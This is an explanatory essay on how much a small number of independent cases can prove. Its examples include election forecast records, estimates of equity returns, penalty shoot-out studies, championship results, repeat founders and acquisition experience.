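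One surprising result can still count heavily against a forecaster who was almost certain, but it does little to separate two cautious ones. In 2016 FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 30% chance and *The New York Times* gave him 15%. His win favoured FiveThirtyEight by a likelihood ratio of 2, which is weak evidence. Some other forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance, and the win favoured FiveThirtyEight over them by a ratio of 30.

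People deferred to FiveThirtyEight in 2016 because it had done well in 2008 and 2012. In the exchange with Gelman, Sean Westwood argued that being right in a previous election is not a good enough reason for trust. One alternative is to average the forecasts instead of choosing among them. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* describes a method that averages within four kinds of forecast, including polls and statistical models, and then averages the four results. It also notes that a method's past accuracy often predicts its future accuracy poorly.

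The paper by Grimmer and colleagues had not appeared in a journal by early 2026, when Knox's website listed it as submitted. Newer work has added many more observations but few elections. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) compared three statistical models with the betting market Polymarket from August 2024 until election day. It judged each model by the profit of an imagined trader who believed the model's probabilities and bet accordingly. No model beat the market on who would win the presidency, though some clearly did in less prominent races.

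Their test covered 41 outcomes, including 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. With a pairwise correlation of 0.2, these would count as only 4.6 independent outcomes. Gelman, whose model was among those tested, still called the test a sample of one, partly because it covered a single national election and partly because one different modelling decision would have changed *The Economist*'s result.

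An exact prediction can be weaker evidence than it looks. *The 2024 US Presidential Election Forecasts*, a review, reports that one state-level model predicted the Electoral College result of 312 to 226 exactly. Trump won all seven close states, and the model did not need separate luck or skill in each one, because a modest lean towards him was enough to get them all right.

Morris's site FiftyPlusOne tested its 2026 model of congressional elections on past races, using only data available before each one. The favourite lost 83 of the 2,129 races forecast, but these races came from just seven election years, from 2012 to 2024. If they were spread evenly across those years and errors in the same year had a correlation of only 0.05, the 2,129 forecasts would count as about 130 independent cases. Morris also built the model after those elections, so its design could reflect what happened in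 them.

### Looking more often does not lengthen the record

Observations can be independent and still add nothing to the accuracy of an estimate. Merton's *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (1980) showed that the accuracy of an estimated average return on shares depends on the length of the record, not on how often prices are sampled within it.

Suppose a share index has returns with a standard deviation of 20% a year, and an investor has 25 years of data. With one return per year, the standard error of the average is 20/√25, or 4 percentage points. Daily prices supply about 6,250 observations but give the same standard error for the average yearly return. A daily return has a standard deviation of 20/√250, or 1.26%, so the standard error of the average daily return is 1.26/√6,250, or 0.016 points. Multiplying by 250 days to convert this to a yearly figure gives 4 points.

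Total growth over 25 years depends only on the first and last prices, because every price in between cancels out. If growth is measured in logarithms, so that the changes add up, average yearly growth is that total divided by 25. Reducing the error to 2 points would take 100 years of data.

Merton's record ran from 1926 to 1978, with a yearly standard deviation of 20.4%. Over 52 years, that gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the average. Shares had returned about 8% a year more than US Treasury bills, so the true average advantage could easily have been anywhere from about 2.5% to 14%. That difference matters to an investor deciding how much to put into shares.

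Frequent data does help to measure how much returns vary, because the size of each day's movement is new evidence. Merton calculated that estimating the variance from yearly data gives an error about 19 times as large as estimating it from daily data.

If a company's yearly sales growth has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, three years of records leave its average growth rate uncertain by about 17 points, whether the founder looks at the figures yearly or hourly. The hourly figures show which hours are busy, but little more about how fast the company tends to grow.

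Other data from the same years can make an estimate more precise. Avdis and Wachter (2016), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the equity premium*, combined share returns with the ratio of dividends to prices. In simulations, their method roughly halved the standard error, as a record four times as long would. Applied to US data since 1953, it lowered the estimated yearly advantage of shares over Treasury bills from 6.4% to 5.1%. The gain in precision depends on assumptions about how dividends and prices move together.

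### When old cases expire

Going further back lengthens a record, but Avdis and Wachter point out that older data may be less relevant today. For example, Merton's figures show that US share returns had a standard deviation of 27.9% a year from 1926 to 1946 and 13.8% from 1946 to 1978. An investor in 1946 who relied on the previous twenty years would have expected swings about twice as large as those that followed.

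Elections change too. In *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025) tested forecasts that use changes in the population's make-up to predict which party will gain. Using elections since 1952, they fitted a model to one election and predicted later ones. The forecasts would have done poorly even with exact knowledge of how the population would change. Knowing the future size of each group of voters is little help if groups change how they vote.

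Using old cases therefore involves a trade-off between noise and staleness. Suppose a founder can look up ten independent sales from each past year, about half of which went through, and the true completion rate has been rising by 2 percentage points a year. Older sales make the estimate less noisy, but they also pull it further below the current rate:

| Years of sales used | Standard error | Error from old data | Combined error |
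|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 points | 2 points | 15.9 points |
| 5 | 7.1 points | 6 points | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 11 points | 12.1 points |
| 20 | 3.5 points | 21 points | 21.3 points |

The combined error here is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. The founder gets the best estimate from about five years of sales. Using twenty years gives a worse estimate than using the last year alone, even though its standard error is the smallest in the table and makes it look precise. In practice the founder does not know how fast the rate is changing, and has to judge it partly from knowledge of the market.

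People can also keep old cases but give them less weight. When FiftyPlusOne judges whether a polling firm favours one party, its historical estimate counts each election cycle half as much as the one after it, so the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The effective sample size of a weighted average is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 2² ÷ (4/3), or 3, so even a century of elections counts as no more than three equally weighted cycles. If each cycle counted 90% as much as the one after it, the limit would be 19.

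Forecasters' records also go out of date, because forecasters change their methods and organisations close. FiveThirtyEight, whose three correct calls in four suggested a wait of 96 years, forecast five presidential elections before its owner shut it down in March 2025. By the last one, Silver had left and was publishing forecasts elsewhere, and Morris produced FiveThirtyEight's forecast.

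## What did larger samples show about penalty shoot-outs and championship results?

Economists first studied penalty shoot-outs with a small sample and later with much larger ones, so the early conclusion can be checked against more data. A shoot-out settles a knock-out match that is still level after extra time. The teams take turns to kick from 11 metres, with five kicks each. If they are still level, they continue in pairs of kicks until one team scores and the other does not. Players score about three kicks in four, so the team kicking first usually takes the lead and the other team must score to catch up. If that pressure makes players miss more often, the team kicking first should win more than half of all shoot-outs.

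Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta (2010), in *Psychological Pressure in Competitive Environments*, tested this idea on 129 shoot-outs from before 2003, when the winner of the referee's coin toss had to kick first. Because the toss assigned the order at random, differences in team quality were unlikely to explain any gap in win rates. The team kicking first won 60.5% of the time.

### From 129 shoot-outs to 7,116

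Kocher, Lenz and Sutter (2012), in *Psychological pressure in competitive environments*, extended the sample to 540 shoot-outs. The share won by the team kicking first fell to 53.3%, which is not significantly different from half. If the original 129 shoot-outs are all among the 540, the team kicking first won 210 of the 411 new ones and lost 201.

In *Psychological Pressure on the Field and Elsewhere*, Palacios-Huerta (2014) collected 1,001 shoot-outs and again found that the team kicking first won about 60%. Rudi, Olivares and Shetty (2020), in *Ordering sequential competitions to reduce order relevance*, found a smaller advantage in 1,623 shoot-outs. But Vollmer, Schoch and Brandes (2024), in *Penalty shoot-outs are tough, but the alternating order is fair*, found no advantage in 1,759 European shoot-outs. Pipke (2025), in *No evidence of first-mover advantage in a large sample of penalty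 shootouts*, found that teams kicking first and second won almost equally often in 7,116.

In the table, the standard error is for a team with an even chance, and the last column shows how high the first team's share had to be to count as significant at the 5% level:

| Study | Shoot-outs | Won by team kicking first | Standard error | Significant above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta | 129 | 60.5% | 4.4 points | 58.6% |
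| Kocher and colleagues | 540 | 53.3% | 2.2 points | 54.2% |
| Palacios-Huerta | 1,001 | 60.6% | 1.6 points | 53.1% |
| Rudi and colleagues | 1,623 | 54.7% | 1.2 points | 52.4% |
| Pipke | 7,116 | 50.2% | 0.6 points | 51.2% |

The 2012 result could not rule out an advantage, because its 540 shoot-outs were compatible with a true win rate for the team kicking first of anywhere from about 49% to 57.5%. Pipke therefore used an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data can reject an advantage larger than a stated size. The 7,116 shoot-outs ruled out any rate more than 1.6 percentage points from 50%, and the limit was 1.8 points after Pipke added the older shoot-outs from Kocher and colleagues. At that limit, a team that always kicked first would win one more shoot-out in about 28 than a team that always kicked second.

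Pressure seems to affect the players. Vollmer and colleagues found that players score about 82% of penalties during matches but only 75% in shoot-outs, mostly because more kicks miss the goal. The drop also appears among regular penalty takers. But in the largest samples, pressure seems to affect both teams about equally.

### Why the first result was likely to be too large

With 129 shoot-outs, any share between about 41% and 59% would not have been statistically significant. If the true rate was 53%, any significant advantage found in a study of that size would have been an overestimate.

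If the team kicking first really wins 53% of shoot-outs, about one in ten studies of 129 shoot-outs will find a significant advantage for that team. In those studies its win rate will average about 61%, almost exactly what the 2010 study reported. An advantage of three percentage points over an even chance will therefore look like 11. With 540 shoot-outs, a little over a quarter of studies would find a significant advantage, and their average would be about 56%. With 7,116, nearly all would, and the exaggeration would disappear.

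This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. If many researchers each look at a small sample, the ones who happen to find a large effect have something to publish. A paper in 2010 reporting that the team kicking first wins 52% of the time would probably have attracted little interest. The economists van Ours and van Tuijl (2026) observe in *Performing under Pressure* that papers finding no advantage now outnumber those finding one, which is unusual for null results. But most of the papers finding no advantage came after a striking claim had given people a reason to look.

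### What a larger sample cannot fix

Exaggeration does not explain every row of the table. Rudi and colleagues' result differs from Pipke's by 4.5 points, which is more than three standard errors of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck. The advantage may have shrunk, since Rudi and colleagues went back to 1970 and most of Pipke's shoot-outs date from 2011 onwards. Alternatively, the two samples may be missing different matches.

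Old match reports often give the score of a shoot-out but not which team kicked first. Rudi and colleagues identified 4,461 shoot-outs but could establish the order for only 36% of them. Suppose kicking first gave no advantage, but newspapers recorded the order in 40% of the shoot-outs that the first team won and 33% of those it lost. The first team would then have won 55% of the shoot-outs with a known order, and collecting more records of the same kind would make this wrong figure look more precise. Pipke's data have gaps too, with usable kick sequences for 7,116 of 18,544 shoot-outs, so the even split depends on the missing shoot-outs being similar to the usable ones.

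The result for the Spanish Cup depends heavily on which records are used. The competition supplied 347 of Palacios-Huerta's 1,001 shoot-outs, and the team kicking first won 72.3% of them, compared with 49.7% of 183 in the German cups. Without the Spanish Cup, the overall figure drops from 60.6% to about 54%. Rudi and colleagues hired three Spanish speakers to search newspaper archives for the same competition. They ended up with 185 shoot-outs in which the kicking order was known, and the team kicking first had won 58% of them. The 14-point gap between the two samples is too large to be luck, so either they disagree about who kicked first in some matches, or they cover very different sets of matches.

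### One competition's history

In Pipke's data, which include youth and women's events, the team kicking first won 52.6% of 78 World Cup shoot-outs and 43.8% of 80 at European Championships. With about 80 shoot-outs the standard error is 5.6 percentage points, so both figures are within about one standard error of 50%. They give a coach little reason to kick first at a World Cup and second at a European Championship. Results vary even more in smaller samples, such as Palacios-Huerta's data for the Gold Cup, the championship of North and Central America, where the team kicking first won seven of ten shoot-outs.

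Testing many parts of a large sample separately can produce significant results by chance. Pipke divided football and ice hockey shoot-outs into 11 periods each, mostly single years, and tested each period separately. Even if shooting order never mattered, there would be about a two-in-three chance of at least one significant result in 22 tests. One test was significant, for ice hockey in 2019, and it favoured the team shooting second.

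Two recent studies found signs of an advantage for the team kicking first in particular periods. *Are penalty shootouts better than a coin toss?* (Csató and Petróczy, 2025) examined 268 shoot-outs in European club competitions and found that the kicking order had no significant effect overall. From 2000 to 2019, though, the team kicking first won roughly 55% to 45%, a lead of more than 10 percentage points. That period happens to contain 129 shoot-outs, the same number as the 2010 study, so the result is a little over one standard error from even. The paper also found a lead of about five points in the knockout stage, which had only 50 shoot-outs apart from finals.

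The evidence from the Dutch cup is stronger. Van Ours and van Tuijl found which team kicked first in 291 shoot-outs over 59 seasons, and that team won 58% of them. It won 63% of the 143 up to 2007 and 53% of the 148 since. They conclude that the advantage existed and then faded, perhaps because teams now practise more. However, the advantage being statistically significant in the first period and not in the second does not establish that it changed. The 10-point difference has a standard error of almost 6 points, so a gap this large would arise by luck about 8% of the time if the advantage had stayed the same. The kicking order is also unknown for another 38 shoot-outs in the earlier period.

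Van Ours and van Tuijl also suggest why kicking order might matter. A miss would have lost the match at once on 18% of the second team's kicks but only 5% of the first team's, and players scored less often under that threat. They estimated the drop at about 20 percentage points, or half that after allowing for how late in the shoot-out the kick came. Pipke, with about 74,000 kicks, found no difference in scoring on potentially decisive kicks.

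### What captains believed and chose

Players and coaches were convinced that kicking first helps without needing a large sample. Palacios-Huerta reports a survey of 242 coaches and players in Spain in which 96% said they would choose to kick first, mostly to put pressure on their opponents. The belief also influenced football's authorities, who from 2017 tried an order known as ABBA, in which the teams take turns to go first in each pair of kicks. Rudi and colleagues calculated that a proper field test would need about 600 shoot-outs and take four years. The authorities dropped the idea in November 2018. Pipke later found records of 44 ABBA shoot-outs. The team that started had won 25 of them, but 44 shoot-outs are far too few to show whether the new order was fairer.

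Captains' actual choices are harder to discover because referees don't have to record them. Kassis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Psychological Pressure and the Right to Determine the Moves in Dynamic Tournaments*, searched the film archives of FIFA and UEFA and found the coin toss for 96 shoot-outs. Only 54 of the captains who won the toss chose to kick first, yet 88% of 340 coaches from Germany, Switzerland and Austria said they would advise their captain to do so.

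The captains have had this choice since July 2003, so the kicking order in later data is no longer purely random. Palacios-Huerta argues that this does not change the average. A shoot-out has one winner, so an order that helps one team must hurt the other. Both captains should therefore want to kick first if that is an advantage in a given match, and second if it is a disadvantage. The toss still decides at random which team gets the better position.

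That argument works only if the two captains would make the same choice. Suppose the order has no effect, the stronger team wins 55% of shoot-outs, and captains of stronger teams choose to kick first while captains of weaker teams choose to kick second. The stronger team then always kicks first, so the team kicking first wins 55%. Kassis and colleagues found some evidence that captains choose according to their own team, since they were more likely to kick second when their goalkeeper was taller than the opponent's. Pipke adjusted for team strength using betting odds and still found no effect of kicking order. In the competitions that Kocher and colleagues had studied, the team kicking first won 53.3% of shoot-outs before the rule change and 50.7% after it, a difference of less than one standard error.

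Kassis and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their 96 shoot-outs. The team kicking first won exactly 48, but the team that won the toss won 58, or 60.4%. They argue that the right to choose is valuable because captains choose well. This result resembles the one from 2010. With 96 shoot-outs, a share has to reach about 60% to be significant, so a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true advantage. Their one-sided test gave a probability of 2.6%, which would double to about 5% if it included equally large deviations in the other direction.

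For evenly matched teams, the explanation also requires the order to change a team's chances by 20 percentage points in a typical match, because only then would a captain who always chose correctly win 60% of the time. Since the overall split is even, the order would have to favour the first team in about half of all matches and the second team in the rest, and captains would have to know which. Alternatively, having the choice might itself help a team, perhaps by giving players confidence. Researchers could test both ideas with more film of coin tosses.

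### What a title proves

Championship finals produce even fewer cases than shoot-outs. Some sports reduce the role of luck by playing a series of games, but it takes a very long series to identify the better team reliably. The table shows how often the better team wins, if its chance is the same in every game and the games are independent:

| Chance of winning each game | Best of three | Best of seven | Games needed for a 95% chance |
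|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 61% | about 269 |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | about 67 |
| 70% | 78% | 87% | about 15 |

A team that wins 55% of games against its opponent would lose a best-of-seven series about two times in five. If we do not know which of two teams is the 55% team, a 4–0 series favours the winner by a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Only the lead counts, as with a broker's record, so a 4–3 series gives a ratio of 55/45, or 1.22, the same as a single game.

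A team has to survive several rounds to win a knock-out cup. In a cup with five rounds, a strong team with a 70% chance of winning each match would win the cup 16.8% of the time, and an average team with a 50% chance would win it 3.1% of the time. Even a clear favourite usually fails to win, but a title is still fairly good evidence of strength, because the strong team is 5.4 times as likely as the average team to win one (a likelihood ratio of 5.4).

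Most of that evidence comes from reaching the final. The four earlier wins contribute a ratio of 3.8, and the final contributes only 1.4. A team that reaches the final and loses still has a ratio of 2.3 in its favour. The Netherlands has lost three finals, but reaching them is better evidence of how good its teams were than losing them.

A final that goes to penalties is even weaker evidence of which team is better. Pipke found that the teams favoured by bookmakers before the match win more shoot-outs. Csató and Petróczy found no such tendency when they measured strength by Elo ratings, which are calculated from past results. Even teams with a clear advantage in the ratings won fewer than half of theirs. But they had only 268 shoot-outs, and the stronger team's advantage is probably small. They cite Alex Krumer's study of national cups, in which teams from one division higher won about 54%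 of the time. A sample of 268 would detect an advantage of that size only about one time in four.

### Does experience of finals help?

World Cup finals offer little evidence for or against commentators' frequent claim that experience of finals gives a team an advantage. In nine of the 23 finals, only one country had played in a final before. The experienced country won five of these (1938, 1950, 1958, 1974 and 2018) and the newcomer won four (1954, 1966, 1998 and 2010). In two of the other finals neither country had played in one before, and in the remaining 12 both had. With nine cases, the standard error of the experienced country's win rate is about 17 percentage points, so the record is compatible with experience being either a large advantage or a large handicap.

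Even a clearer record would be hard to interpret. Good teams reach more finals, so experienced finalists might win more often because they are better. The players who gained a country's experience may also have retired. When France beat Croatia in the 2018 final, none of its players on the pitch had played in its previous final 12 years earlier, although its coach, Didier Deschamps, had won the 1998 final as captain.

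Shoot-outs allow a slightly better test because they happen more often. Kassis and colleagues found that teams that had been through a shoot-out earlier in the same tournament were, if anything, less likely to win the next one, though the effect was only weakly significant. They also found that winning the toss helped senior teams, who won 43 of 65 shoot-outs after doing so, but not youth teams, who won 15 of 31. They attribute this partly to the senior captains' experience, but the difference between the two groups was also only weakly significant.

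In Argentina's 1988–89 league season, every drawn match ended in a shoot-out for a bonus point, so teams had a reason to practise them. Pipke reports that the team kicking first won only about 46% of the 131 shoot-outs. Palacios-Huerta interpreted this as a sign that practice helps players control their nerves. The figure is well below the 60% that Palacios-Huerta found elsewhere, but within one standard error of 50%. If kicking first gives no advantage in general, there was no advantage for practice to remove.

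Individual players take very few shoot-out penalties. In the 11 seasons that Vollmer and colleagues studied, nobody took more than the Italian midfielder Jorginho, who scored nine of his 11. A player with the average 75% chance of scoring would do at least that well 46% of the time. Distinguishing a player who scores 85% of the time from an average one would take about 130 kicks, or about 130 years at Jorginho's rate.

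## Do people who sell, buy or found companies repeatedly get better at it?

Founders who sell one company usually face people who have done many deals. *Why Are Serial Acquirers Different in the US?* (Karolyi, Liao and Loureiro, 2025) covers 49,239 acquisitions by listed companies from 2000 to 2018. *Serial acquirers*, companies that bought at least two others within three years, made 74% of the acquisitions by American buyers. The buyer's bankers and lawyers have often worked on many more deals.

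There is little direct evidence on what this imbalance costs a first-time seller. A good test would compare similar owners selling for the first and second time, but the closest studies measure something else.

Cuypers, Cuypers and Martin studied 1,241 deals between listed American companies in *When the target may know better* (2017). They counted the acquisitions each side had completed in the previous ten years and measured how much its market value changed around the announcement, beyond what the general market would predict. The more experienced side captured more of the joint gain. Each extra past deal was worth about $2.7 million to that side, with a 95% range of roughly $1.2 million to $4.3 million. Buyers had completed four more deals than sellers on average, which would shift about $12 million in their favour. The average seller still gained $76 million.

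These sellers were listed companies, and their experience came from buying other companies, since a company can rarely sell itself more than once. The result suggests that experience as a buyer also helps a company when it sells, but it does not show how much a founder with no deal experience loses. Cuypers and colleagues note that earlier researchers had blamed private sellers' smaller gains on inexperience without measuring it.

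They also reported a weakly significant finding that experience matters less in friendly deals. But more than 99% of their deals were friendly, so the comparison depends on about eight hostile ones.

### Hiring someone else's experience

Owners who lack experience can hire advisers who have it. *Does Hiring M&A Advisers Matter For Private Sellers?* (Agrawal, Cooper and colleagues, 2014) examined 4,468 sales of private companies between 1980 and 2010. Sellers who hired advisers received significantly higher valuations, and those with top-tier advisers did better still, although comparable listed companies sold for more.

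Larger companies hire advisers more often, so in a simple comparison the benefits of size would appear to come from advisers. The researchers used five statistical methods to correct for this. Two match sellers on recorded characteristics, and would still overstate the benefit of advisers if companies with some unrecorded advantage, such as unusually loyal customers, were both more valuable and more likely to hire one. The other three need a factor that affects whether a seller hires an adviser but does not otherwise affect the price, and such a factor is hard to find.

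If advisers get sellers more money at buyers' expense, buyers should do worse when the seller has an adviser. Agrawal and colleagues at first reported that buyers' returns were significantly lower in such deals. The journal version, *Does Hiring M & A Advisers Matter for Private Sellers?* (2023), reports only "some evidence" of this.

Advisers also have interests of their own. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared houses that estate agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. In nearly 100,000 sales around Chicago, the agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Agents typically keep a small percentage of the price. An agent who keeps 1.5% earns only $150 by holding out for another $10,000, and so has a reason to encourage a quick sale.

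Later research has weakened this evidence. In the working paper *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (2018), Liu, Nowak and Smith found a similar premium of 3 to 4% in Phoenix and Atlanta. It disappeared when they adjusted for the wording of the listings, which can describe features missing from the usual data, such as a new kitchen. In *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2020), Liu, Nowak and colleagues concluded that the earlier premiums came from such omitted information. Agents may also write better descriptions of their own houses, in which case adjusting for the text would hide some of their extra effort, but the simplest explanation is that agents owned better houses.

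Company sales can have this incentive problem even if house sales don't. Suppose an adviser earns 2% of the price, and nothing if the sale collapses. A buyer offers $20 million for a company that is worth $18 million to its owner. Asking for $21 million works nine times in ten and otherwise drives the buyer away. Before fees, asking gives the owner an average of $20.7 million, more than accepting would. The adviser would earn $400,000 for certain by closing now, but only $378,000 on average by asking. An honest adviser might still recommend asking, but the fee gives them a reason not to.

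### Founders who succeed again

There is better evidence about people who found companies repeatedly. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) followed 8,753 founders of venture-backed companies and counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. After adjusting for industry, year, location and other factors, the paper estimated that founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 21% for first-time founders and 22% for founders who had failed before. An earlier draft gave the last two figures as 18% and 20%, which people still quote.

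Having founded a company before therefore seems to help little by itself. Failed founders had an advantage of 0.9 percentage points over first-timers, with a standard error of 1.8, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of about four points. A previous success added another 8.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9. Only about 260 founders in the data succeeded with their first company and then started another, so the true benefit could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points.

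Gompers and colleagues considered three explanations for the benefit: skill, reputation and selection. Some founders may be better than others, but if skill never changed, failed founders should do worse than first-timers, because failure suggests lower skill. Suppose 20.9% of first-timers succeed, everyone tries again, and 30.3% of those who succeeded do so again. For the overall success rate to stay at 20.9%, only 18.4% of those who failed can succeed the second time. The estimate for failed founders was 21.8%, slightly above the rate for first-timers.

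Founders who failed the first time may have learned something from it, but selection is at least as good an explanation. About 12% of the founders who succeeded the first time reappear in the data with another venture-backed company, compared with about 7% of those who failed. Many of the other failed founders had given up or been turned down by investors, so the ones who found new backing were probably more promising than the average founder who failed.

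Selection could also contribute to successful founders' advantage if investors learn more about them during the first venture and back only the best. Gompers and colleagues found that founders who started again within three years, leaving investors less time to learn about them, still benefited from a previous success. The benefit was also no larger when one of the original investors funded the new company. These findings make it less likely that investors' private knowledge explains the pattern, but they don't show how founders who never received funding again would have done.

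Reputation could make success repeat itself even if the first one was luck. Engineers, suppliers and customers may prefer to deal with a founder who has already taken a company public, and their support makes the next company stronger. The success rates of companies with different kinds of investors fit this explanation, but they also fit skill:

| Founder's record | With an experienced investor | With a less experienced investor |
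|---|---|---|
| First company | 20.9% | 14.3% |
| Failed before | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| Succeeded before | 32.2% | 31.6% |

Experienced investors may be better at spotting talent, or their reputation may attract staff and customers to the companies they back. Neither advantage adds much for a founder who has already succeeded.

The researchers also tried to separate timing from management. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had started in a good industry and year tended to choose a good one again, which suggests that timing is partly a skill. These founders also did better than their new competitors. But founders who had beaten their competitors the first time were no better at choosing the next industry and year. Gompers and colleagues conclude that a good record attracts resources, which improve results.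 The computer founders of 1983 all benefited from one boom, though, so their successes are not hundreds of independent signs of good timing.

The evidence best fits some lasting difference in skill, with reputation adding to its effect. An investor should give one past success some weight, but about 70% of previously successful founders did not succeed the next time.

### Practice without clear results

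Companies that buy others can get far more practice than founders. Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999), in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*, studied 449 acquisitions and found that buyers with no experience or a lot of it did better than those in between. Deals also went better when the target resembled the buyer's earlier targets. They suggest that companies apply the lessons of their first acquisition to businesses that are too different from the first, and only later learn to tell the cases apart. Philip Morris, for example, did well with Miller beer, then tried the same approach with 7-Up and lost money.

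The rising side of the U could also appear without any learning. Companies whose first few acquisitions go badly may stop buying companies, so those with many past deals would be the ones that were good at acquisitions, or lucky, from the start.

Managers may not even know whether a past acquisition succeeded. The buyer often merges the acquired company into its own operations, so there are no longer separate accounts to check. The organisation scholars Barbara Levitt and James March used the term *superstitious learning* for cases where people feel sure they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. The idea goes back to B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which pigeons fed at regular intervals began repeating whatever they had been doing when the food appeared.

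Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious learning in strategic events*, argued that confidence can grow faster than competence when results are unclear, because managers treat the number of deals they have done as a measure of how good they are. In a 2005 working paper, *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, Zollo analysed 167 acquisitions by 29 American banks from 1986 to 1995. Managers rated their banks' acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". These ratings were almost uncorrelated with how the bank's shares performed over the following three years, relative to companies of similar size and valuation. The correlation was 0.063, or −0.004 when returns were calculated another way.

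Unclear results make learning harder, even apart from the small number of cases. Suppose a manager wants to know whether a practice, such as keeping the target's senior staff, improves acquisitions. If ratings have a correlation *r* with the true results, the practice's apparent effect on ratings is multiplied by *r*, and the number of cases needed to detect it grows by 1/*r*². The manager needs four times as many acquisitions with a correlation of 0.5, and about 250 times as many with 0.063. Three years of share returns also reflect everything else a bank did, so the ratings may be more accurate than the 0.063 correlation implies. But if managers consistently overrate their own deals, even an unlimited number of deals would not correct the error.

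When results are clear, people can learn quickly from a few attempts. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017) covers 48,336 plays of a game in which people see values one at a time and try to stop at the highest, rather like an owner deciding which bid to accept. The average person played about seven times. Players improved rapidly in their first few games and came within five to ten percentage points of the best possible success rate. The improvement was similar after the researchers accounted for the possibility that better players kept playing longer. Zollo's banks had more practice than these players, with an average of 11 earlier acquisitions. Acquisitions are also much more complicated than the game, so clear feedback probably explains only part of the difference.

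### When past success goes with worse results

Zollo then calculated what share of each bank's earlier acquisitions its managers rated as successes. Banks with a higher share did worse on their next acquisition, and the gap was larger for banks with more experience. The gap was smaller for banks that had more written tools for managing acquisitions, such as checklists, integration manuals and staffing models, and for banks whose earlier targets had varied more in profitability before the purchase.

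The table uses Zollo's estimates to show how the next three-year return changes when the share of past deals rated successful is one standard deviation (about 38 percentage points) higher. Each row after the first changes one characteristic of the bank by one standard deviation.

| Type of bank | Change in next return |
|---|---|
| Average in all three respects | −14 points |
| More experience (about 21 past deals instead of 11) | −32 points |
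| More written tools (8 or 9 instead of 5) | +5 points |
| More varied past targets | 0 points |

Zollo argues that writing a manual forces managers to compare their experiences and say why they think something worked. Variety among deals makes it harder to assume that the next one will be like the last. But banks that write manuals may also be better managed in other ways.

Zollo considered reversion to the average as another possible explanation. A run of good results usually includes some luck, so the next result tends to be closer to the average. This would make a successful bank's next deal worse than its own previous ones, but not worse than other banks' deals. Successful banks should still be somewhat ahead if banks differ in skill, and level with the others if they don't. Zollo found that banks with better-rated records did worse than the others, which simple reversion cannot produce.

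Reversion to the mean can create a spurious negative link between past ratings and later returns when a researcher compares each deal with the same bank's average, because earlier good deals raise that average. Zollo's main calculations did not make that comparison. The effect would also be weak here, since it requires past ratings and later returns to measure much the same thing. As a check, Zollo tested whether the negative link grew with experience, as it should if experience makes managers overconfident.

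The result has two other weaknesses. Managers gave their ratings in 1996, after all the deals, so the ratings may not reflect how confident they felt when they made the next purchase. The 167 deals are also not independent, because only 29 banks made them. If a bank buys two others a year apart, both three-year returns include the same two years of its share price. With a correlation of 0.5 between deals by the same bank, the sample would count as about 49 independent deals, and the standard errors would be nearly twice as large as Zollo reported. The increase in the effect with experience would still be more than two standard errors from zero, but the effect for an average bank would not be.

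### What 89 studies show together

Individual studies of acquisition experience disagree, partly because most are too small. Langosch and Tumlinson's *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?* combined 89 studies covering 83,132 deals. The average correlation between experience and performance, after adjusting for the factors each study considered, was 0.03, with a 95% range of 0.01 to 0.05.

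This is a very small effect. If half of all buyers were experienced and half of all acquisitions succeeded, a correlation of 0.03 would mean that experienced buyers succeeded 51.5% of the time and the others 48.5%. Detecting a correlation that small with the usual 80% power takes about 8,700 deals. The average study had 934, so it had only about a 15% chance of finding a significant effect. Many of the studies that found no significant effect are therefore compatible with the combined result. But Langosch and Tumlinson estimated that 77% of the variation between studies reflects real differences in their settings or methods rather than chance.

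The choice of performance measure made a large difference:

| Measure of performance | Studies | Correlation with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 49 | 0.01 |
| Accounting ratios, such as return on assets | 21 | 0.03 |
| Managers' own assessments | 14 | 0.13 |

Neither of the first two figures is significantly different from zero. Langosch and Tumlinson argue that experience helps with details that managers can see and investors cannot. Zollo's results suggest a less flattering explanation, that experience makes managers more satisfied with their deals. Both could be true, and the data cannot distinguish between them. Without the self-assessments, the case that experience improves results would be much weaker.

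The benefit of experience also seemed larger in studies that covered many industries (0.04) than in those limited to one (0.00). Langosch and Tumlinson take this to mean that experience matters most when deals are complicated. The correlation was higher for experience from the last five years (0.05) than for experience from longer periods (0.02), but that difference could easily be chance.

### Serial acquirers and the spacing of deals

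Some companies are consistently better buyers than others, at least in the US. Karolyi and colleagues measured how the buyer's shares moved, relative to the market, in the 11 days around each announcement. American serial acquirers tended to keep getting similar returns, whether good or poor. Deal characteristics such as size and method of payment explained at most 9% of the variation in returns. The buyer's identity explained 36%, or 20% after correcting for how much chance alone would explain when each company has few deals.

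This persistence mostly disappeared outside the US, except in high-technology industries. Karolyi and colleagues suggest that weak buyers in other countries stop making acquisitions, while weak American buyers keep making them. If so, an American company's long record of acquisitions is not a sign that it is good at them.

Persistent success also doesn't show improvement, since a company can be good at buying from the beginning. Serial acquirers had lower average returns than buyers as a whole, both in the US (2.1% versus 3.2%) and elsewhere (3.2% versus 3.9%). This may be because investors expect frequent buyers to make more acquisitions, so each announcement surprises them less and moves the share price less.

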